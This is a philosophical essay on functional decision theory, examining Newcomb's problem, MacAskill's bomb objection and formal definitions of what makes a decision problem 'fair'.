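# Fair decision problems and the bomb case against functional decision theory

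## Prediction problems, functional decision theory and the bomb case

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of what it is rational for an agent to choose, given what she believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* to replace the two theories that dominate the philosophical debate, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). All three lead to the same choices in ordinary life, but they differ when somebody has predicted what the agent will do and set the payoffs accordingly. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that agents who follow FDT do at least as well as anyone else in such problems, as long as the problem is "fair". The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) raises a well-known objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He describes an agent facing a live bomb and argues that, according to FDT, she ought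 to set it off.

### Newcomb's problem

The dispute goes back to a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy in such cases has already forecast what the agent will do and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind. The agent knows all this and can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The dollars stand for units of utility, so the agent's attitude to money makes no difference.

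According to EDT, an agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. She asks what she would expect to find in box B on learning that she had one-boxed, and then what she would expect on learning that she had two-boxed. One-boxers find it full 99 times in 100 and two-boxers once in 100, so the sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

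She one-boxes. With these stakes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than chance.

According to CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, so here she should take both boxes instead. The contents of box B are already fixed, and her choice can't change them. Let *p* be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, which is more whatever *p* is. A causal decision theorist can accept that one-boxing would be good news, but in CDT only an act's efficacy counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws this distinction in its treatment of a related problem, noting that an act can be auspicious without being efficacious.

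But the predictor can follow this reasoning too. She foresees that CDT agents will take both boxes and leaves box B empty, so they get $1,000 while one-boxers get a million. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that a rational person is not at fault for missing out.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. In the 2020 survey behind PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured two. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) constructs a version of the problem that somebody could stage. It concludes that in this version the one-boxer's taunt, "why ain'cha rich?", has as much force against FDT as against CDT.

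EDT also has a problem case, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares did not simply adopt it. In the smoking lesion problem, which they take from Brian Skyrms, smoking is harmless. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows the standard form of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refraining does nothing to prevent cancer. More refined versions of EDT escape this case, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is so contrived that philosophers should drop it. A CDT agent smokes, and most people think she is right. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule under which an agent smokes in the lesion problem and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

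### Two calculators

The payoffs in the two problems have the same structure, so Yudkowsky and Soares locate the difference in how the correlation arises. A predictor gets her answer by building an accurate model of the agent and seeing what the model does, while a lesion involves no such model.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the relation between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same function. They illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work and somebody types 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but it would be odd to imagine one calculator correctly giving a different answer while the other still showed 7336, because both depend on the same arithmetic. An agent and an accurate model of her are related in the same way, whether the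 model is a simulation, a set of notes or a picture in the predictor's head. Errors weaken the dependence but don't remove it. A cosmic ray might disrupt one calculator, but anyone who sees 7336 on the other still has excellent grounds for guessing what the first one shows.

Mere correlation is different: if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green leaves the other pink. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the statement of FDT published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, gives a version with people, in which 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her deliberation has no bearing on her eye colour and therefore none on the forecast.

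According to FDT, an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that would be best, taking into account everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, she compares two suppositions. If her procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model of it almost certainly did too, and box B is probably full. If it outputs "both boxes", box B is probably empty. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT, though she reaches them by different reasoning. In the lesion problem, neither supposition changes her chance of having the lesion, so she smokes.

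Yudkowsky and Soares also put the three theories into symbols. Let *V* be utility, *a* an act and *x* what the agent has observed. Let *P* be her probabilities and *G* a graph of what depends on what. The agent picks the *a* that maximises one of these expectations:

- EDT: E(*V* | Act = *a*, Obs = *x*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets a variable directly and lets the change affect only what depends on that variable. A CDT agent applies the operator to her physical act. An FDT agent applies it to the output of the function she is computing, an approach Levinstein and Soares summarize as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The change then affects both the predictor's forecast and her physical act.

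The bomb case depends on another difference in those lines, which is how they treat the observation *x*. Under EDT and CDT, the agent takes *x* as given, so every possibility in which she sees something else drops out of the sum. Under FDT, *x* is an input to the function. It determines which output she is now choosing, but the possibilities in which she would have seen something else stay in the calculation.

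Functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its actual one, and there is no agreed account of what would follow from that. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this gap, as do Levinstein and Soares. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, thinks it leaves the theory with no content.

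### When the agent can see the money

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent does not know what is in box B. In Gary Drescher's variant, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put the $1 million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full and must decide whether to take both or only box B.

CDT agents take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. This time EDT agents do the same, because they can see the million and their choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. FDT agents take only the million. As Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an FDT agent considers what would have happened if taking both boxes were the right choice according to FDT, rather than what would happen if she took both. The predictor would probably have foreseen that choice and left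 box B empty. Seeing the million doesn't change her reasoning. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal that later rejected it, calls recommendations of this kind "insane".

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that most people already accept the same reasoning when the story is different. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay. They know this in advance, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent with two full boxes should take both. Yet the two problems have the same structure, because in each somebody hands over something worth $1,000,000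 after predicting that the agent will later forgo $1,000.

Both stories depend on the difference between an act and a policy. An act is what the agent does in the situation in front of her. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. In the transparent problem there are two things she might observe and two acts available, which makes four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, each policy has a definite expected value, reckoned from before the forecast:

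| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

If we compare acts once the full box is in view, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. But if we compare policies, the best policy that includes taking both when the box is full is worth $979,010 less than the best policy that doesn't. Both calculations are correct. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to formulate FDT as a choice among policies, but they write in terms of acts for simplicity and think the two formulations differ only in some problems with several agents.

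Examples like these support the main argument for FDT, the performance argument. Roughly, a decision problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on the procedure by which she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT agents systematically get less utility than agents who follow a rival theory. Since the point of a decision theory is to get people what they want, they take this as a reason to think that FDT may be correct.

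### The bomb

MacAskill agrees with something like the spirit of that test and argues that FDT fails it badly. The following case is meant to show this.

An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb. If she takes Left, the bomb will go off and she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and put nothing there if she forecast Left. Her failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life ahead of her, and she knows that she will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice.

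Most of these details rule out an easy defense of choosing Left. The agent will meet nobody else, so she cannot gain a reputation by being stubborn. Because the predictor is dead, there is no one left to bargain with or deter. The open box and the note leave her in no doubt about where the bomb is. And $100 is trivial beside a happy life, so the size of the saving can't be a reason to choose Left.

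A CDT agent takes Right because taking Left would cause a horrible death, while taking Right would cause the loss of $100. An EDT agent also takes Right because, once she sees the bomb, learning that she had taken Left would be terrible news.

FDT agents take Left, provided that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, which the original wording doesn't specify. The reasoning is the same as with the transparent boxes. If the agent's procedure outputs "Left" when she sees a bomb, the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there was never a bomb and she takes an empty box for free. If it outputs "Right", there is almost certainly a bomb and she pays $100. FDT does count burning to death against Left, but with a weight of one in a trillion trillion. Left therefore wins unless she considers that death worse than losing about $10²⁶. An agent who did, or who thought death infinitely bad,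 could follow FDT and still take Right, but the usual discussion assumes that she doesn't consider it that bad.

Defenders of FDT do not generally claim that MacAskill has misapplied it. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, which replies to the critique, accepts that an FDT agent takes Left. Armstrong (2026) agrees in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, and accepts the death as a consequence of a policy that works in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. Armstrong describes the disagreement as one in which critics judge the branch and defenders judge the policy.

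MacAskill states the complaint as a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs: when a decision-maker is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each available act would bring, she should choose the act that brings the most. He regards this as a constraint on any plausible decision theory. For readers who think that nobody should ever be fully certain of an empirical fact, he adds that a very similar principle requiring only near-certainty would serve the same purpose. The agent in the bomb case knows what each box will bring her, so she violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she takes Left.

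Strictly, an FDT agent violates it with the transparent boxes too, since she can see $1,001,000 and takes only $1,000,000. But the million is there because the predictor correctly foresaw that she would leave the thousand. The agent who takes Left in the bomb case gets no such benefit from her disposition. She takes Left even when she sees a bomb there, and the bomb is there only because the predictor wrongly forecast that she would take Right.

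That makes it unclear what the case proves against a theory whose defenders claim success only in fair problems. Is a problem still fair when the agent's misfortune comes from a predictor's error about her rather than anything she did? And if the answer depends on whether her "behaviour" includes what she would have done in situations she never faced, does the fairness restriction already assume what critics like MacAskill deny?

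## What functional decision theorists mean by a fair problem

No decision theory gets the most utility in every problem, because for any theory someone can invent a problem that punishes its followers. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone except them, leaving them poorer than everyone else however well they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is true of FDT too, and one of their own examples is a mind reader who gives the million only to agents who follow EDT. Schwarz, a critic of FDT, makes the same point. He says a wise engineer would not build an FDT agent if someone were set to offer FDT agents a choice between bad and worse while giving CDT agents great options.

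So the performance argument can't rest on agents' total results across all imaginable problems. The restriction to fair problems is meant to give functional decision theorists a principled way to exclude the mind-reader cases while keeping Newcomb's problem, where FDT agents get most of their advantage over CDT agents.

### The alphabet dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with a deliberately silly rule, "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Agents who follow the rule do badly in most problems, but they do very well if a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else.

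Suppose an agent can take an amber box holding $10 or a blue box holding nothing. The predictor adds $1,000,000 for any agent who she predicts will take the amber box because "amber" comes before "blue" alphabetically. An agent that chooses alphabetically takes the amber box and leaves with $1,000,010. FDT, CDT and EDT agents also take the amber box, but they do so because $10 is better than nothing, so they leave with $10. These three agents get $1,000,000 less than the alphabetical agent for the same act, even though their reason for it was sensible.

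Even if the FDT agent understands this arrangement perfectly, it won't help her. Taking the blue box would only lose her the $10. She also can't get the million by resolving to go by the alphabet just this once, because she would be doing it for the money, and the predictor pays only agents who would have gone by the alphabet anyway. With enough warning she might have found a way to turn herself into an alphabetical agent, but a CDT agent might have done the same. The result is therefore no evidence of which agent is better at choosing.

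Yudkowsky had used a similar example in a 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In it, a superbeing rewards people who choose by describing the options in English and taking the alphabetically last one, but gives nothing to people who choose the same option for another reason. The post also mentions a superbeing who rewards people born with a certain gene, whatever they choose. Yudkowsky objects that in both cases the agent's choice makes no difference to the reward. In Newcomb's problem it does, and the predictor "only cares about your predicted decision".

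### Actions and decisions

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which presents FDT's immediate predecessor, Yudkowsky (2010) used this contrast to classify problems. A problem is action-determined if the agent's payoff depends only on the action she performs. An example is a choice between two open boxes that were filled without regard to who would be choosing. A problem is decision-determined if the payoff depends only on what she decides, however she reaches the decision. This class is wider because it includes problems in which other people respond to the agent's decision before she carries it out.

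Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent acts, based on its forecast of her decision, so two agents could perform the same action and get different amounts. If an agent decides to take both boxes but a muscle spasm leaves her holding only box B, she has performed the one-boxer's action, but box B is probably empty because the predictor forecast her decision, not the spasm. The alphabet dilemma is in neither class, because its agents make the same decision and perform the same action but get different payoffs.

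Yudkowsky claimed that an evidential or causal decision-maker would choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems" if she could. This early form of the performance argument already applied only to certain problems.

We can describe a problem in terms of "the decision" when the agent has only one to make. In the transparent boxes problem, the predictor responds to what the agent would do on seeing box B full, even when the predictor then leaves it empty, so we need to consider the agent's whole policy.

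### The wording of the definition

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior ...". They describe this definition as informal. Schwarz quotes a slightly different sentence from the manuscript he refereed, in which the outcome depends on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior" in the dilemma. People who work on logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, also use a third wording, in which payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. Some of these differences determine whether a given problem counts as fair.

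The condition about beliefs prevents losses caused by bad information from being blamed on an agent's decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that giving an agent a model of the world in which she is playing checkers, when she is actually playing chess, "wouldn't tell us much about her decision-making skill". Similarly, an agent who wrongly believes that Newcomb's predictor is a fraud may take both boxes and lose a million, and her decision theory need not be to blame. Beliefs can be accurate without being certain. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether box B is full, but she knows the predictor's record and gives the right odds. Schwarz puts two question marks after this condition when quoting it. It is a little odd in a definition of fair *problems* because it concerns what the agent knows, so the same set of boxes could be fair to a well-informed agent and unfair to a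 misinformed one. The third wording leaves the condition out.

"Depends only on" can't be quite literal. The payoff in the smoking lesion problem depends partly on a lesion the agent can do nothing about, yet Yudkowsky and Soares count the problem as one of FDT's successes against EDT. They must therefore allow luck and background facts to affect what an agent gets, provided that these don't favour one decision procedure over another that leads to the same behaviour. (Schwarz has a more serious objection to the phrase, which is that the two sides disagree about what sort of dependence it refers to.)

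The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude problems that reward agents for their behaviour in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind reader who gives an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The mind reader responds only to behaviour, not to reasoning, so a definition that mentioned only behaviour would count her problem as fair. But the agent isn't in Newcomb's problem when they meet, and nothing the agent does at that moment will earn the money. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same rule to CDT. They do not count it against CDT that its agents would do badly if somebody punished everyone who takes $100 in a separate problem where taking it is sensible.

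What makes a problem fair depends mostly on what "behavior" means. It could mean only what the agent actually does, or it could include what she would have done if things had gone differently. The manuscript's wording makes clear which is meant. The 2017 wording leaves it open, but an example soon after the definition shows which meaning Yudkowsky and Soares need.

A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Because she doesn't want to expose herself, she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the blackmail letter. CDT and EDT agents would pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so she blackmails them. She leaves FDT agents alone because she predicts that they would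 refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a case where FDT agents do better than both rivals. Yet if the blackmailer never errs, an FDT agent never receives a letter and so never refuses anything. She keeps her $1,000 because she *would* refuse if she received one. If "behavior" meant only what an agent actually does, her payoff would depend on something other than her behaviour, and the problem would not be fair. The same is true of the transparent boxes and of Parfit's hitchhiker, who gets a lift because of what he would do once he reached the city.

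Even if the blackmailer can err, an agent's expected loss still depends on her policy for a letter that may never come. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. An agent with a policy of refusing then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while an agent with a policy of paying always gets a letter and loses $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after she receives a letter. If the error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost more than $1,000 on average and she would pay.

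The third wording explicitly mentions policies, so it admits all of these problems without any argument over what counts as behaviour. The word "directly" is also useful, because an agent's algorithm always affects her payoff indirectly, by determining what she chooses. The restriction is meant to exclude payoffs that would change if we swapped the algorithm for another that leads to all the same choices.

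### Two formal definitions

The two definitions below make that last thought exact. The "policy-based" definition uses the wide reading of "behavior", and the "act-based" definition uses the narrow one. Neither the definitions nor their names come from Yudkowsky and Soares.

An algorithm is any complete procedure for choosing, such as FDT, CDT, or a memorized list of answers. Let *O* be the set of things the agent might observe in the problem. An algorithm *f* has a policy, which assigns an act *f*(*o*) to each observation *o* in *O*. If the algorithm sometimes chooses at random, let *f*(*o*) be the probability it gives to each act. Let P(*u* | *f*) be the probability that an agent running *f* ends up with payoff *u*, calculated at the start of the problem, before she observes anything.

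A problem has policy-based fairness if the following holds for any two algorithms *f* and *g*:

- if *f*(*o*) = *g*(*o*) for every *o* in *O*, then P(*u* | *f*) = P(*u* | *g*) for every payoff *u*

In a fair problem, any two algorithms with the same policy face the same distribution of payoffs. The payoffs they actually get may still differ because of luck.

Act-based fairness requires more. Two things have to hold for any *f* and *g* and any observation *o*:

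- P(*o* | *f*) = P(*o* | *g*)
- if *f*(*o*) = *g*(*o*), then P(*u* | *f*, *o*) = P(*u* | *g*, *o*) for every payoff *u*

The upper line means that an agent's algorithm doesn't affect which situation she ends up in. The lower line means that, once she is in a situation, her outcome depends only on her act there. Choosing whether to carry an umbrella meets both conditions. The weather is the same for everybody, and in the rain everyone with an umbrella stays equally dry, whatever they would have done in sunshine. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which of two questions an agent has to answer, and that her prize depends partly on how she would have answered the other one. Her algorithm doesn't affect the coin toss, so the upper condition holds, but the lower one fails.

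Every problem that is fair in the act-based sense is also fair in the policy-based sense, because algorithms with the same policy perform the same act after every observation. The converse is false. The two definitions agree when the agent could observe only one thing, since a policy for a single observation is just an act.

The alphabet dilemma fails both. The only possible observation is an amber box with $10 in it beside an empty blue one. The alphabetical agent and the FDT agent both take the amber box, but the alphabetical agent gets $1,000,010 and the FDT agent gets $10.

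A predictor who scans for CDT also fails both. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who scans the brain of an agent called Carl, finds that he follows CDT and punishes him for it. They agree that this is unfair to Carl. A formal test of the case compares Carl with somebody who has memorised what CDT recommends for every observation in the problem and looks up the answer. The two have the same policy, but the predictor punishes only Carl. Newcomb's predictor may also scan brains without making the problem unfair, so long as she uses the results to forecast what people will choose and pays them according to the forecast.

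Newcomb's problem is fair in the policy-based sense. The agent can observe only one thing, an open box beside a closed one, and all agents who make the same choice face the same odds, whichever algorithm led them to it. Because there is only one possible observation, the problem is also fair in the act-based sense.

A causal decision theorist could object to that second verdict. The formal version of the act-based test identifies the agent's situation by what she can observe, but the theorist might insist that standing before a full box and standing before an empty one are different situations, even if they look the same. One-boxers face a full box 99 times in 100 and two-boxers once in 100, so the upper condition fails if these count as different situations. That would match Yudkowsky's earlier judgement that the problem is not action-determined. The objection does not affect the policy-based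 verdict, because a policy can only respond to what the agent observes.

But the calculation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about everybody who has the same policy. Suppose she correctly forecasts 99% of one-boxing FDT agents but only 60% of one-boxing EDT agents, perhaps because their reasoning is harder to follow. The FDT agents can then expect $990,000 and the EDT agents $600,000 for the same act, and the problem is unfair in both senses. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent one-boxes "so long as you one-box predictably". The word "predictably" matters because an agent who is hard to predict may get less money for a reason that has nothing to do with what she chooses.

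In Nozick's original version, the predictor also leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to choose at random, say by tossing a coin. Whether this clause is fair depends on what counts as the agent's behaviour. If behaviour includes the probability the agent gives to each act, as in the definitions above, the clause is fair, because everyone who gives even odds is treated the same. If behaviour means only which boxes the agent ends up taking, the clause is unfair, because it penalises a method of choosing. Someone who takes one box because of a coin toss does worse than someone who takes it without tossing a coin.

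The transparent boxes problem is fair under the policy-based definition but not under the act-based one. If the problem starts before the forecast, the agent might see either both boxes full or one of them empty. An agent who would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full sees them full 99 times in 100, and an agent who would take everything sees them full once in 100. What an agent sees therefore depends on her policy, so the problem lacks act-based fairness. It still has policy-based fairness because each of the four policies has one distribution of payoffs, whatever algorithm produces the policy. The same is true of Parfit's hitchhiker and the blackmail problem.

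| Problem | Policy-based | Act-based |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet dilemma | Unfair | Unfair |
| Scanning for CDT and punishing it | Unfair | Unfair |
| Paying people who would two-box in some other problem | Unfair | Unfair |
| Newcomb's problem | Fair | Fair, unless the hidden contents of box B count as part of the situation |
| Transparent boxes, from before the forecast | Fair | Unfair |
| Blackmail, from before the forecast | Fair | Unfair |

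The act-based definition therefore excludes the problems in which FDT beats both rivals at once. It leaves Newcomb's problem, where EDT agents do as well as FDT agents, and the lesion problem, where CDT agents do as well as FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares want to show that one theory can beat both of the others in a single problem, so they need the policy-based definition or something close to it.

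### Punishing two-boxers

Yudkowsky and Soares sum up their case that Newcomb's problem is fair by writing that the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". She treats agents who make the same choice alike, even if they have nothing else in common. She leaves the box empty for CDT agents, for a person who takes both boxes out of unthinking greed, and for an agent who picks whichever option comes first alphabetically, if the options are called "both" and "one". She fills it for EDT agents, FDT agents, and somebody who always takes one of anything because she thinks it lucky.

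An agent only has to take one box predictably to get the high payout in Newcomb's problem, but a CDT agent in the alphabet dilemma gets nothing extra whatever she does. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the difference that matters. They write that one can argue that agents have no say in which decision procedure they have, but that it is "quite another thing" to argue that they have no say in what they do.

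CDT agents recognise that their act costs them the money, at least if asked early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow an argument for this from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the predictor made her forecast, because it would cause the predictor to fill box B. She would decline a binding commitment not to smoke in the lesion problem, even if it took effect before the cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health. Yudkowsky used these cases to show that Newcomb's problem and the lesion problem differ in a way that matters to a decision.

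The same offer of a commitment separates Newcomb's problem from the unfair ones. Committing to take the amber box wouldn't help a CDT agent in the alphabet dilemma, since she was going to take it anyway and would still get only $10. Carl can't save himself from the scanner by committing to any act, because he would have to stop following CDT. In Newcomb's problem, he could get the million by committing to take only the opaque box, even if he went on following CDT for the rest of his life.

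I think this shows that the predictor's rewards depend on behaviour and not on the reasoning behind it, as Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem requires.

It does not show that two-boxing is a mistake. Causal decision theorists can still reply, as they usually do, that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this reply begs the question against a new theory unless it has independent support.

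### How much Yudkowsky and Soares claim

Functional decision theorists word the performance claim in several ways, some stronger than others. Next to the definition of a fair problem, they write that FDT "does appear to be superior" to CDT and EDT in all fair problems. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the three theories lead to the same choices in most everyday problems, so none of them can be superior there. In the manuscript sentence that Schwarz quotes, they claim more carefully that FDT performs at least as well as the other two, and often better.

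FDT's proponents mainly claim that they know of no fair problem where FDT systematically does worse than a rival. The word "systematically" allows for bad luck. In Newcomb's problem, one FDT agent in a hundred finds box B empty and leaves with nothing, while a lucky CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000, and neither outcome counts against the claim. They also write that they have not managed to construct an "intuitively fair" problem that FDT loses. This is some evidence for the claim but far from a proof, because the people who searched were the ones who proposed the theory, and they relied on intuition to decide which problems qualify.

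In one place they go further and claim that an agent who reasons as FDT requires has "the optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters". The paper does not prove this. Elsewhere they admit that FDT's odder recommendations, such as refusing to pay a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived, might lead a reasonable person to expect it to fail some fair test that nobody has thought of yet. They do not know whether FDT is optimal among decision theories, or even how to define optimality formally.

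They write that a general-purpose theory may match or beat all its rivals in fair problems "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized", and they would like a simple formal criterion so that they could test this claim more systematically. The policy-based definition is one candidate, but it doesn't remove a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares had already noticed. The difficulty arises in a game where somebody punishes every player who makes the same choice as a copy of one particular FDT agent.

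## Problems that the definition of fairness handles badly

In a footnote to their definition of a fair problem, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who owns a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while a CDT or EDT agent might win it.

### Acting like a copy of Fiona

Suppose each player must press a red or a green button. A copy of Fiona sits in another room with the same buttons and instructions, and a player wins $100 by pressing a different button from the copy. If the copy presses red, anyone who presses green gets $100 and anyone who presses red gets nothing, whatever their reasoning. Payoffs depend only on behaviour, so the game is fair on the 2017 wording. It also meets both the policy-based and act-based definitions.

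Fiona still leaves with nothing. She reasons exactly as her copy does, so both press the same button, and she expects $0 whether she chooses red or green. Carl can treat the copy's choice as a fact about somebody else. If he works out that Fiona presses red, he presses green and collects the money.

Taken literally, the definition implies that a game FDT agents systematically lose is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They think we should compare her result with Carl's in an "act differently from Carl" game, which Carl would always lose. But they admit they have no principled, general way to turn a problem unfair to one theory into a matching problem unfair to another, and they don't know whether a match always exists.

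A simpler game shows why the formal definitions don't help. Suppose Fiona gets $100 for pressing green and nothing for pressing red, with no copy involved. Each act has the same payoff as before, and she wins easily. Red loses in this game whatever her procedure outputs, whereas in the copy game the losing button is whichever one her procedure outputs. The definitions don't distinguish the two games because they compare only what each policy pays.

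The game looks much less unfair if the copy is of whoever is playing. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant describes a version of this in a comment on a post by cousin_it (2014), *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that chooses among whole policies.) Two identical copies of a person face identical choices between A and B, and they win only if they choose differently. They always lose if each copy's situation fixes its choice, but they win half the time if each can toss its own coin. The game is equally hard for followers of every theory.

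The same switch can change which theory's followers get more money. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Fiona and her twin cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while Carl and his twin defect and get $1,000 each. Suppose instead that everybody plays against the same copy of Fiona, who cooperates because she thinks she is facing her twin. Fiona still gets $1,000,000, but Carl defects and gets $1,001,000.

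Excluding every problem that contains a copy of one particular agent would make it harder to count some of FDT's own successes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each get $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Ten FDT agents vote, while ten CDT agents stay home unless they already expect the others to vote. But a CDT agent who joined nine FDT agents and expected them to vote would vote too, and would do as well as they did. FDT's advantage in this example comes from replacing the whole group along with the agent.

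### Payment for a choice in another problem

Yudkowsky and Soares classify as unfair the case of a mind reader who pays people for being disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem, because those people aren't facing Newcomb's problem when they meet her. Bentham's Bulldog, who uses a similar case against FDT, argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way, because it too makes the money in a box depend on an agent's judgement about a decision problem.

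Agents in Newcomb's problem at least face the choice that the predictor forecasts. This isn't always true when the boxes are transparent. If the predictor never errs, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full never faces that choice.

One way to decide whether a situation belongs to a problem is to ask whether any policy would bring an agent into it. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who would leave the $1,000 sees two full boxes, so that situation belongs to the problem. In the case Bentham's Bulldog describes, no policy brings an agent before Newcomb's predictor, so the choice of boxes belongs to a different problem. This seems a reasonable reading of "the dilemma at hand", though Yudkowsky and Soares don't give it.

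*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, discusses the case under the name "Newcomb's Revenge". The agent may take or leave $1,000. A predictor called Omicron simulates her in Newcomb's problem and also gives her $1,000,000 if she would take the $1,000 there. A CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000.

The reply traces the FDT agent's loss to deception. It proposes that in a fair problem the agent knows everything about the set-up in advance, including what kinds of simulation she might be in. An FDT agent who knew that she was in the world of Newcomb's Revenge would count two instances of her procedure, the real one facing Omicron and the simulated one facing what looks like Newcomb's problem. There are four combinations:

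- both leave the $1,000: $0
- only the real agent takes it: $1,000
- only the simulated agent takes it: $1,000,000
- both take it: $1,001,000

She would take the money in both places and do as well as the CDT agent. To make her lose, Omicron has to convince the simulated agent that she is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares require accurate beliefs, but in Newcomb's Revenge the real agent's beliefs are all accurate, and only the simulated agent has a false one. One commenter found it odd to demand that a simulated agent know the truth, because telling a simulation what it is would make it useless for predicting real behaviour. The reply's author answered that an agent doesn't need to know whether she is real or simulated, and needs only the right probabilities for the kinds of simulation that exist.

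That creates a difficulty, which the author illustrates with two problems that an agent cares about equally. In the first, she faces Newcomb's problem with small stakes of $1 and $1,000. In the second, Omicron simulates her in that small problem and pays $1 billion if she takes both boxes there. An FDT agent who thinks she might be in either problem takes both boxes, because one-boxing would gain her about $1,000 in the first and lose her $1 billion in the second. FDT therefore has no fixed answer to Newcomb's problem until we specify which other problems the agent might be in and how likely they are.

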